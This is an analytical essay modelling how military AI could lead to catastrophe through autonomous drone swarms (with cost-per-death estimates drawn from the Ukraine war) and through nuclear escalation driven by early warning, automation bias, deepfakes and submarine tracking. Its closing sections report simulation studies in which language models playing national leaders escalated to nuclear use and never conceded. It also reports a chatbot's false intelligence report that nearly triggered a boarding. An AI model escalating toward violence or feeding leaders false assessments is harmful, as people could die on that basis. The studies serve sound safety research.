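# Modelling separate and interacting pathways from military AI to catastrophe

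## Military AI, catastrophe and the idea of separate pathways

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, including planning tools, weapons, and software that recognises targets or detects missile launches. There is a small literature on whether it could contribute to a global catastrophe. Some writers fear mass killing with cheap autonomous weapons. Others fear a nuclear war that no government wanted, or a race between states to build advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work) before anyone knows how to control it. Each of these is a pathway, meaning a chain of events from a use of military AI to a catastrophe, in which each step has a probability given the steps before it.

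Military AI predates the worry that it could lead to catastrophe. In the late 1980s the United States developed software for planning the transport of troops and supplies, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), by a Harvard study group. In April 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out targets in surveillance data. Two months later Google published the transformer, the design behind today's general-purpose language models. States that could not afford to train such a model can now license one, which lowers the barrier to military AI for smaller countries.

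### Four kinds of system

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States has offered the United Nations a definition along the same lines. Critics object that it takes in naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues report in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). The category is blurred in practice as well. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into, may wait for a human's approval on one mission and attack by itself on the next. For a recent case, Founders Pledge, in *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), cites early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks on to a Russian soldier's face and then fires. (Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving,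 and will come up again.)

Armed forces are also building organisations around such machines. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of robotic systems across all the services (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. The planners are to choose a commander by 7 January and reach initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new combatant command needs legislation, though the two officials in charge of the planning wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not provide it. The mission covers unmanned capabilities in general, including drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target,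 so the size of the command will be a poor guide to how many weapons choose their own targets. The command is separate from the regional unit that Stassis (2026) covered in *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit* in April.

A decision-support system recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir took over from Project Maven, merges streams of intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). At the conference where that official spoke, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. At that pace, about 340 targets a day, it is fair to ask how much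 people still decide. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would put such tools under the same oversight as weapons, because their test is whether machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without a human supervisor. For tracing pathways, it is better to treat advisory tools and weapons separately, because a person using an advisory tool may catch an error before anyone fires, and the chance of that is a separate step in the pathway.

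Early-warning systems detect missile launches and help leaders to judge whether an attack has begun. Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that the existing American systems are semi-automated, and that the current modernisation of US nuclear command has raised the question of how far AI should process, verify and present the warnings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative goes further in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), arguing that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems and that the safety frameworks to manage this do not exist.

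Military staffs also use general-purpose chatbots of the kind that civilians use. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at a US special operations command used one while preparing an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board before officials looked harder and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The account comes from nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a repost of a CNN story by Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen. It is based on four unnamed sources, two of whom described the preparations to board.

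### Catastrophe, and the chance of one thing given another

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills many millions of people or wrecks the world's political and economic order. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A catastrophe can be global without being existential. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, puts the likely deaths from a large nuclear war at between one and seven billion in the first year. Even one billion deaths would be a global catastrophe, but most of humanity would still be alive. Whether the war would also be existential depends on what the survivors could rebuild, which has its own probability. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. If it were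 permanent, it could be existential even if few people died at the start.

Steps of this kind call for conditional probability. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the chance of B once A has happened:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), and therefore P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The Chinese ship can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose that, once the aircraft were in the air, the boarding had an 80% chance of going ahead, and that a boarding had a 2% chance of leading to war between the United States and China. The chance of a boarding followed by a war was then 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, or 1.6%. Each further step in a pathway adds another multiplication. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) accused the technology world of inventing doomsdays while ignoring a real one. The word "almost" fits the boarding much better than the war, because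 US forces came close to a boarding, but nobody knows how close a boarding would have come to a war.

### Aguirre's three reasons

The idea that military AI could lead to catastrophe by more than one route goes back at least to a November 2020 essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Aguirre was writing for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. He had the impression that some of them considered autonomous weapons unimportant, and he gave three reasons to think otherwise.

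Aguirre saw the governance of autonomous weapons as a precedent and a dry run for the governance of advanced AI, because both involve a race between rivals, secrecy, state involvement and systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. In both cases, he argued, the danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. The institutions that now discuss AI tend to leave out military questions in order to reach agreement, so they get no practice at the hardest part. A reader who commented on the essay doubted that the landmine treaty had taught anybody much about coordinating on advanced AI. Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was the better comparison and had taught something.

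Aguirre also argued that some autonomous weapons amount to a new type of weapon of mass destruction. His test is whether one person with very little support can use the weapon to directly kill many people. Rifles and tanks fail because the number of deaths grows roughly in proportion to the number of soldiers. A swarm of small armed drones that find their own victims would pass, and Aguirre expected such drones to be cheap.

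His remaining reason concerned war itself. Autonomous weapons could cause less collateral damage, which may make governments more willing to strike targets in other states. They could also upset the balance of military power. Aguirre worried most about machines that fight other machines. A commander wants a weapon to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon, so designers have a motive to make weapons less predictable. Both sides also compete on speed. He expected this to lead to exchanges that nobody can foresee and that move too fast for people to stop.

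He backed this with a comparison of expected deaths. If a war between human armies kills D soldiers and has a probability p of escalating into a nuclear war that kills N people, expected deaths are D + pN. If machines replace the soldiers, no soldiers die and the probability of escalation becomes q, so expected deaths are qN. Using machines therefore reduces expected deaths only if q − p is smaller than D/N. If D is 50,000 and N is one billion, the probability of escalation must rise by less than 1 in 20,000.

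The algebra is sound, but the argument depends on the sign and size of q − p, for which Aguirre gives reasons but no measurements. The same critical reader thought that incidents that kill fewer people at the outset should, other things equal, be less likely to escalate. In that case q could be lower than p, and automation would reduce both the initial deaths and the risk of escalation. The reader also calculated that if automation cut the 87,000 yearly deaths in state-based conflicts by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives in three decades. Aguirre had estimated that a 10% relative increase in the chance of nuclear war would cause between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. The lives saved slightly exceed the very bottom of that range but fall far short of almost all the rest. However, the range assumes the 10% increase, which the reader considered too pessimistic.

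The three reasons link the weapons to catastrophe in different ways. Mass killing by drone swarm is a catastrophe that the weapons would cause directly. In the argument about war, the weapons raise the probability of a disaster that could happen without them. The argument about precedent is indirect, since a failure to agree on a weapons treaty would leave states less prepared for a later and larger problem. Aguirre presented the reasons as a list, but he also connected them. He suggested that drone swarms might have a lower threshold for accidental escalation than other weapons of mass destruction, and he described international instability as a risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being one itself.

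### The threat multiplier

*Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), written by Christian Ruhl for Founders Pledge, also covers early-warning and decision-support systems, whereas Aguirre had excluded AI that only helps people decide. It shifts the emphasis from drone massacres to what Ruhl called strategic risks. These include faster decisions, automation bias (people trusting a machine's output more than they should), the greater number of accidents in complex systems, and military competition over AI, which may erode the caution that advanced AI will need. Founders Pledge's summary of the research, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that activates pathways to great-power war, nuclear war and disasters with advanced AI.

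The summary includes a diagram titled "The Autonomous Risk Landscape", which Ruhl based on the literature he had reviewed. It shows "flashy" problems in orange, "boring" but neglected ones in light green, and global catastrophic risks and existential threats in dark green. Orange and light green grade problems by how much attention they attract, while dark green marks a type of outcome. This suits a donor who wants to know where a grant would do the most good, but it is only a start for estimating risk because the colours don't give probabilities.

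The phrase "threat multiplier" assumes that military AI acts on a threat that already exists. Nuclear war is such a threat, since it was possible before anyone built a military neural network, and AI may make it more or less likely. But a drone swarm that kills a city's population would be a new threat, with no earlier version to scale up. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke consider both possibilities, asking when military AI might be a global catastrophic risk in its own right and when it might contribute to others.

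Later writers have mostly concentrated on the nuclear pathway. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk in the field. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could help to trigger a nuclear war by flooding leaders with information and speeding up escalation. If they are right, this pathway needs no advanced AI and could lead to catastrophe before loss of control became possible. The probabilities along it may also change over time. Horowitz (2026) lists miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled war among the possible dangers to nuclear stability, and adds that automation bias may become less likely as armed forces gain experience with AI. Few people have written out any of these chains of events in full.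 *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same criticism of work on AI risk as a whole, where warnings of extinction are common but step-by-step accounts of how it would happen are scarce.

### One risk, three risks, or three with links

These could be one risk, three separate risks, or three linked risks. If they are all forms of one risk, such as a great-power war fought with AI, a single estimate covers them and anything that eases tension between the great powers reduces them all. If they are separate, each needs its own estimate and remedy, and reducing the danger from drone swarms does nothing about false missile warnings. If they are linked, a remedy for one may lower or raise another, and a donor or defence ministry that ranks them one at a time may choose badly.

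The total risk also depends on how the pathways are related. If each of the three has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1% when the three can only happen together and 3% when no two can happen together. If whoever made the estimates assumed each time that the other two pathways were inactive, the true figure could be higher than 3%.

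## Mass killing with autonomous weapons

On this pathway the weapons themselves do the killing, so the chain is short. Somebody produces lethal drones cheaply and in very large numbers (M). They have the means to bring the drones within reach of their victims (L). Defences cannot stop most of them (F). Somebody decides to use them (U), and the deaths reach a catastrophic scale (C). The probability of the whole chain is

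P(M) × P(L | M) × P(F | M, L) × P(U | M, L, F) × P(C | M, L, F, U).

For autonomous drones to cause a global catastrophe, someone must first produce them, which takes factories, money and software that can pick out a person. The drones must then be transported close to their targets, since small drones do not fly far. Defences must fail in many places, and keep failing once the victims know what is coming. Then a leader who wants mass death must decide to launch the drones, or an error or a hacker must set them off. The decision comes this late in the order because a leader who expects defenders to shoot the drones down has little reason to launch them. Finally, the attack must hit many cities, because even a massacre in one city falls well short of a global catastrophe.

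### Why autonomy could make killing scale

A pilot who steers each drone to its target can fly a limited number in a day. Suppose 1,000 pilots each fly ten drones a day and half of the drones kill someone. They kill 5,000 people a day, and doubling that number would take another 1,000 pilots. If the drones find their own targets, deaths depend on the number of drones and their success rate, and no longer on the number of pilots. This change is the basis for Aguirre's claim that such weapons are weapons of mass destruction.

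Ukraine has moved partway toward this with drones that people still pilot. Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told Reuters that his troops make up about 2.5% of the country's military personnel and caused about a third of Russian losses over the past year (ForUA, *У ЗСУ назвали вартість знищення одного окупанта за допомогою дронів*, 2026). His figures warrant some caution because he was describing his own troops' record.

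People still have to build, move and launch autonomous drones. But nuclear weapons need an industry behind them too, and Aguirre's definition depends on how few people it takes to use the weapon. He concedes that the term "weapon of mass destruction" is poorly defined, and that some people would reserve it for weapons that destroy widely or kill indiscriminately. He answers that chemical weapons count even though they leave buildings standing, and that a germ made to attack only certain people would still qualify. His argument for the label seems right, but it doesn't establish how many people autonomous weapons could kill in practice.

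### The $400 death

Aguirre's estimate from 2020 has three inputs. A small armed drone might cost $100 if a factory made it in bulk, half of the drones might succeed, and delivery might double the cost:

cost per death = price × delivery factor ÷ success rate = $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400.

Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Aguirre estimated that a nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions in development. He cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton strike on San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. He thought a major military could develop such a drone weapon within a handful of years, with a fairly minor programme.

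The war in Ukraine now offers some evidence on each input, though none of it comes from fully autonomous swarms. Aguirre's price looks too low, at a quarter of the cost of the small piloted drone in Chiu (2026), *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*.

The success rate looks too high, at least against soldiers. President Zelensky says Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026), or about 830,000 a month. In June its forces logged just over 200,000 drone hits (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів*, 2026). That is roughly one hit for every four drones made, and many of the hits were on vehicles and equipment. Drones killed or severely wounded 32,739 Russian soldiers in September, about 70% of Russia's losses that month, according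 to Ukrainian figures reported in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). That is one casualty for about every 25 drones produced. The ratio is crude, because some of those drones are used only for surveillance, some intercept other drones and some are in storage. Soldiers also disperse, dig in and jam signals, which a crowd in an unwarned city would not do.

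Nobody has published a figure that would test the doubling for delivery. A reader criticising Aguirre's essay pointed out that $100 drones fly only about 100 metres, and that consumer models with a range of a few kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. According to Rushton, drones make movement deadly up to about 20 kilometres from the Ukrainian front. Attacks on cities further back use larger machines, so a doubling is probably too little for an attack on distant cities.

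Aguirre's sum has no separate input for interception, and interception rates have changed quickly in both directions. Ukraine's rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March (Kossov, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, 2026). Ukraine's interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, and Russia responded with jet-powered models, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026). The share that Ukraine stopped then fell. In the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet-powered drones and stopped 91% of the other long-range ones (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026).

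Two Ukrainian figures give the cost per casualty directly. Brovdi told Reuters that his forces spend about $918 for each soldier they kill. РБК-Україна's *У Міноборони розповіли, скільки витрачають грошей на знищення техніки росіян* (2026) reports the defence ministry's figure of about $3,000 for each soldier hit. Both are far below the $10,000 implied by 25 drones per casualty at $400 each. Perhaps the officials assign part of the cost to the vehicles and guns that the same drones destroy.

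| Assumptions | Cost per death | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's inputs | $400 | $40 million | $400 million |
| A $400 drone, other inputs unchanged | $1,600 | $160 million | $1.6 billion |
| The same, with 77% intercepted | $7,000 | $700 million | $7 billion |
| The same, with 91% intercepted | $17,800 | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
| Brovdi's figure | $918 | $92 million | $918 million |
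| Defence ministry's figure (includes wounded) | $3,000 | $300 million | $3 billion |

The rows with interception assume that Aguirre's 50% applies only to drones that get past the defences, though he does not specify this. They also use interception rates for much larger drones. Even so, the table suggests that Aguirre underestimated the cost by a factor of between two and 45. The higher cost could stop a terrorist group but not a major power, since $18 billion is well within a large military budget.

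### From a massacre to a global catastrophe

Aguirre's example of 100,000 deaths would be among the worst massacres in history, but it would not be a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues set their threshold at one million deaths, within a few years at most and across several regions of the world. They concluded that swarms were unlikely to reach it in the near future. (They considered the nuclear uses of military AI much more dangerous.)

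Their argument rested partly on cost. A North Korean nuclear warhead costs between $18 million and $53 million by the estimates they cite, so a state that already has nuclear weapons gains little by buying $40 million worth of drones to do similar damage. They judged swarms less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Swarms are even less cost-effective by the Ukrainian figures.

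Maas and colleagues also argued from production levels, but their evidence is now out of date. They relied on a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Jane's that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Ukraine now makes that many drones of all kinds in two hours, and Zelensky's target is 20 million a year. The two figures cover different categories, since the forecast probably concerned larger aircraft, but small drones are the ones that matter for this pathway. Brovdi says that late payments from allies hold his forces back and that manufacturers could make more (Arhirova 2026, *Crimea strikes could rise sevenfold if Western funds came faster*). Maas and colleagues did note that a state facing an equal opponent might expand production rapidly.

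Their conclusion has held up better than their argument from production. At Aguirre's success rate, 10 million drones would kill five million people, but Ukraine's drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 soldiers between January and late October. Civilian deaths were also low relative to the number of drones launched. Ukraine intercepted more than 7,100 long-range attack drones and decoys in October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Russian strikes of every kind killed 534 civilians that month, according to a headline carried by h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Neither campaign aimed to kill as many people as possible, so these numbers don't set an upper limit on deaths. They do show that producing drones in large numbers falls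 far short of causing mass death when the other steps are missing.

### Objections from Bogosian

Kyle Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a 2017 post for the effective altruism community, argued against a ban on autonomous weapons. In the discussion of mass attacks below the post, one objection was that drones are poor value because "You can already kill someone for a quarter", the price of a bullet. The reply was that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomy reduces. The war in Ukraine supports this reply, since Ukraine's drones cost hundreds of times more than a bullet and still cause most of the casualties.

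Another objection was that defenders gain the same technology. If terrorists can build insect-sized drones, counterterrorism agencies can use similar ones to find their workshops, and new weapons have seldom shifted the balance between types of groups in a predictable way. A commenter answered that guns, explosives and nuclear weapons all increased the number of civilians that a group of fixed size could kill. Both claims can be true because two armies may stay evenly matched while each becomes more able to kill civilians, and this pathway depends on that increased ability. The race between interceptors and jet-powered drones fits Bogosian's expectation that defenders adapt, though they took months to do so and would not have that long in a surprise attack.

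Bogosian also expected automation to spread slowly, and noted that tank crews had shrunk only from six to four in 70 years. Small drones have spread much faster than that, but it is harder to say whether full autonomy will too.

On the decision to use the weapons, one commenter warned that soldiers might refuse to help a president who had lost an election and would not leave, whereas a robot army would obey whoever held the codes. Bogosian replied that machines able to run a whole army would need something like general intelligence, so people could demand that they have a decent moral compass. Another commenter doubted that general intelligence would be needed, because many narrow systems could do the job together. The doubt seems well founded for mass killing, which requires much less capability than running an army. Maas and colleagues list genocide and mass repression at home among the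 cases that need more research. A government that turned such weapons on its own population would already control the territory, and its victims would have no air defences, so two of the five steps would be nearly complete at the start.

Aguirre gives further reasons a leader might choose these weapons. They leave territory undamaged and habitable, and they can target people by ethnicity or uniform, which makes mass killing easier to rationalise. In reply to his critic, he agrees that small states are a far greater worry than terrorists acting alone. Maas and colleagues also doubt that terrorists could prepare a global attack without anyone noticing.

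### Turchin's four conditions

Turchin (2018), in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, took the usual objections to the idea and turned each into a condition that would have to hold. He arrived at four main ones:

- Advanced AI arrives late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap, below $1 each in his summary and below $10 in his more detailed discussion.
- Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
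- The great powers adopt a military posture that favours swarms as a strategic weapon able to kill civilians.

Turchin set the price condition at $10 a drone by assuming that no superpower would pay more than about $100 billion for one weapon, and dividing that by a world population of roughly 10 billion. Drones at $400 each are far above that price. His explanation of how prices could fall also relied on a projection that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021, whereas Maas and colleagues put 2020 sales at around five million. But $10 is the price for threatening everyone on Earth. A catastrophe that killed ten million people would not require drones that cheap, so his conditions are stricter than a model of global catastrophe should use.

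Judging by the war in Ukraine, the condition on defences holds only in some months. On posture, both sides there build millions of drones, mostly to fight an army or destroy infrastructure. A strategy of killing millions of civilians would be a further step.

Turchin estimated the chance of drone swarms causing human extinction at about 1%, but did not derive this figure from the probabilities of the separate conditions. He thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. The deaths in such a war could not be attributed to this pathway alone.

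On its own, this pathway requires an industrial state or something close to one, millions of machines that can find people without human help, transport to many populated areas, defences that fail to catch up during the campaign, and a leader willing to give the order. It does not require nuclear weapons. It does not require advanced AI either, because recognising a human being is a narrow task. Turchin argues that advanced AI would pre-empt this pathway, because it would bring larger dangers before anyone had built enough drones. However, an out-of-control AI could also turn an existing drone army on people.

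## Military AI and the outbreak of nuclear war

There are already enough nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet and Chinese blocs alone. Maas and colleagues report that some climate scientists think even 100 bombs on cities would produce enough smoke to cripple farming worldwide, and that others dispute their models. Military AI could therefore lead to catastrophe without killing anyone directly, by making a government more likely to use the nuclear weapons it already has.

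A government might use them on purpose, because AI has convinced it that it can win by striking first. War could also come through inadvertent escalation, a conflict growing more severe although no side intended it to. Maas and colleagues, who follow a typology by the scholar James Johnson, describe three forms of this. Leaders may act on false information, a third party may provoke two nuclear powers into fighting each other, or people and machines may fail together and cause a launch that nobody properly decided on. (They reserve the word "inadvertent" for action on false information.)

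They then list six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. Most involve nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the sensors, links, weapons and people through which a state orders a nuclear strike or prevents an unauthorised one.

### Letting a machine give the order

Military AI could lead to nuclear war most directly if it were allowed to authorise a launch, or to choose targets without supervision once a leader had ordered one. The Soviet Union came close to automating the launch with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which officers could switch on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with a few people still involved. A modern version with faulty sensors could launch missiles in response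 to an attack that never happened.

An automated nuclear launch cannot happen if a person has to give the order, and few governments seem to want to remove that person. Some American commentators have called for an AI-supported Dead Hand, but senior defence officials have rejected the idea. Maas and colleagues saw no sign in 2023 that Chinese programmes were focused on automated launch. They also mention that there are too few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train AI to pick nuclear targets.

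### Less time, and more trust in the machine

AI can also put pressure on the leaders who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Hypersonic glide weapons use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them late and may have less than ten minutes. AI also speeds up conventional fighting, so a leader may have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons with a poor understanding of how the conflict reached that point.

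A short window makes false alarms more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the sensors.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much depends on that kind of judgement. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, then

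P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 1%.

An officer who ignores the alarm will be right 99 times in 100. But in a severe crisis, a leader may put the chance of an attack that day at 1% before the alarm sounds. The same alarm then looks 99% likely to be real, although the sensors are no more accurate.

Automation bias can remove the kind of doubt that prevented escalation in 1983. If software merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment, an officer may have no quick way to check how the software reached it. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that leaders could come to rely on an AI adviser enough to carry out its proposals with minimal deliberation. The adviser would then be making the decisions in practice. In the case of the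 Chinese ship, officials caught the chatbot's mistake after aircraft had taken off, and a missile warning might leave them less time to catch an error.

Horowitz expects experience to reduce this bias. That seems plausible for drones and targeting software, which soldiers use every day, but less plausible for nuclear warning, where operators have never seen a real attack and can learn only from drills and false alarms.

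Maas and colleagues point out that a rival's beliefs about a state's AI can be enough to cause a rushed decision, even if the state has not deployed that AI. Such beliefs are hard to correct because, as AI Frontiers notes, an intelligence agency can count ships and warheads but not a model's abilities. Americans misjudged even countable weapons in the 1950s, when they wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in bombers and then in missiles.

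The best protection is a nuclear force that can survive an attack. A leader with such a force can wait for a second sensor to confirm a warning, or even for the first explosion, and still retaliate.

### Failures and attacks from outside

AI can affect nuclear forces through systems that people don't think of as nuclear. Maas and colleagues give electrical grids, computers that provide intelligence and the platforms that carry warheads as examples. AI that balances a power grid could cut the supply to a radar station during a crisis, and commanders could mistake the blackout for the start of an attack. Backup power or a quick call to the grid operator would prevent this, but people who review the safety of nuclear command may never look at the grid's software.

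A fourth way is through the information that leaders receive. A government might, for example, respond to a faked video of troops mobilising as if it were real. Deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, according to AI Frontiers. A third party could use them to set two rivals against each other cheaply. The obvious defences are independent intelligence and direct contact between the two sides. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, described contact between the American and Chinese militaries as the most effective way to avert mistakes and miscalculation.

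AI can also help hackers attack nuclear command systems directly, whether or not those systems use AI. An attack might disable communications or lead to an unauthorised launch. The victim might also misread the attack's purpose. China has land- and sea-based weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attack on a network that serves its conventional missiles could look like an attempt to disarm its nuclear ones. Britain is less likely to make this mistake, because its nuclear weapons are all at sea and its nuclear command system does not support conventional operations. Separating nuclear from conventional networks would therefore reduce the danger, as would better cyber defence. Maas and colleagues thought it unclear whether AI would help defenders as much as attackers.

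### Finding hidden forces

Sixth, military AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers and lead to a deliberate war. Missile submarines deter an attack because the enemy can't find them. If the enemy could track them with cheap naval drones and better analysis of sensor data, it would be more tempted to strike first.

A first strike would still be a bad gamble unless the submarine tracking were nearly perfect. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and an enemy can locate each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of locating all four is p⁴. At p = 0.5 that is about 6%, and at p = 0.9 it is 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one submarine survives to retaliate. Few leaders would accept those odds in peacetime. But the country that owns the submarines doesn't know p. If it fears that the enemy has found them, it may decide in a crisis to fire before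 it loses them. More submarines, quieter ones and decoys would help, as would an agreement not to send tracking drones near them.

Maas and colleagues note that autonomous craft can loiter near nuclear forces for longer than crewed ones, and a defender may mistake them for scouts ahead of a first strike even when they are only there for surveillance. Maas and colleagues add that states competing for a nuclear advantage may adopt AI before it is safe.

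The fast machine-to-machine exchanges that worried Aguirre could also start a nuclear crisis. For example, two navies might patrol the same strait with robot boats programmed to return fire. If one boat mistook a collision for an attack, the two fleets could destroy each other before any officer could intervene. Each government would then have to decide whether the other attacked deliberately. AI Frontiers predicts that opposing military AI systems will first meet in a real confrontation, with no chance to rehearse, because no state will reveal its systems in advance. Requiring a person to approve return fire would slow the exchange, but a navy could lose its boats if the attack were real.

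### Language models in simulated crises

There has never been a nuclear war between states, so researchers use simulations to study how one might start. Since 2024, several groups have run these simulations with language models in the role of national leaders.

Rivera and colleagues simulated a world of eight fictional nations, with a single model controlling all eight in each run. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs each. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, even in a scenario that began with no conflict. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained for safety or to follow instructions, used them in about 7% of its actions. One of its stated reasons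 was "We have it! Let's use it." No model showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days in any scenario, and all five built up their military capacity.

These models are now old, and the study was a proof of concept. In a larger study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both players moved simultaneously. On each turn, they assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

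The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Payne gave each action a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war (an attack on the enemy's capital and cities), but showed the models only descriptions in words. Each model reached the four nuclear thresholds in the following shares of its games.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
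|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic strike in 76%. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

No model chose any of the eight options with negative values, which included a symbolic gesture of restraint, a proposed ceasefire and surrender. The mildest option chosen, valued at zero, returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions and accounted for 6.9% of actions. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never made a concession, even when they were losing.

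### How much the rules explain

Payne's game included random accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the player who suffered the accident knew about it. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that they could only increase escalation.

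Accidents also account for two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose such an attack deliberately. Three of Payne's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing it too, but his main text, which describes both accidents in detail, is more credible. The 14% for GPT-5.2 therefore reflects Payne's accident rule at least as much as the model's choices. The accidents still illustrate that a leader who has already climbed close to the top of the escalation ladder has little room for error.

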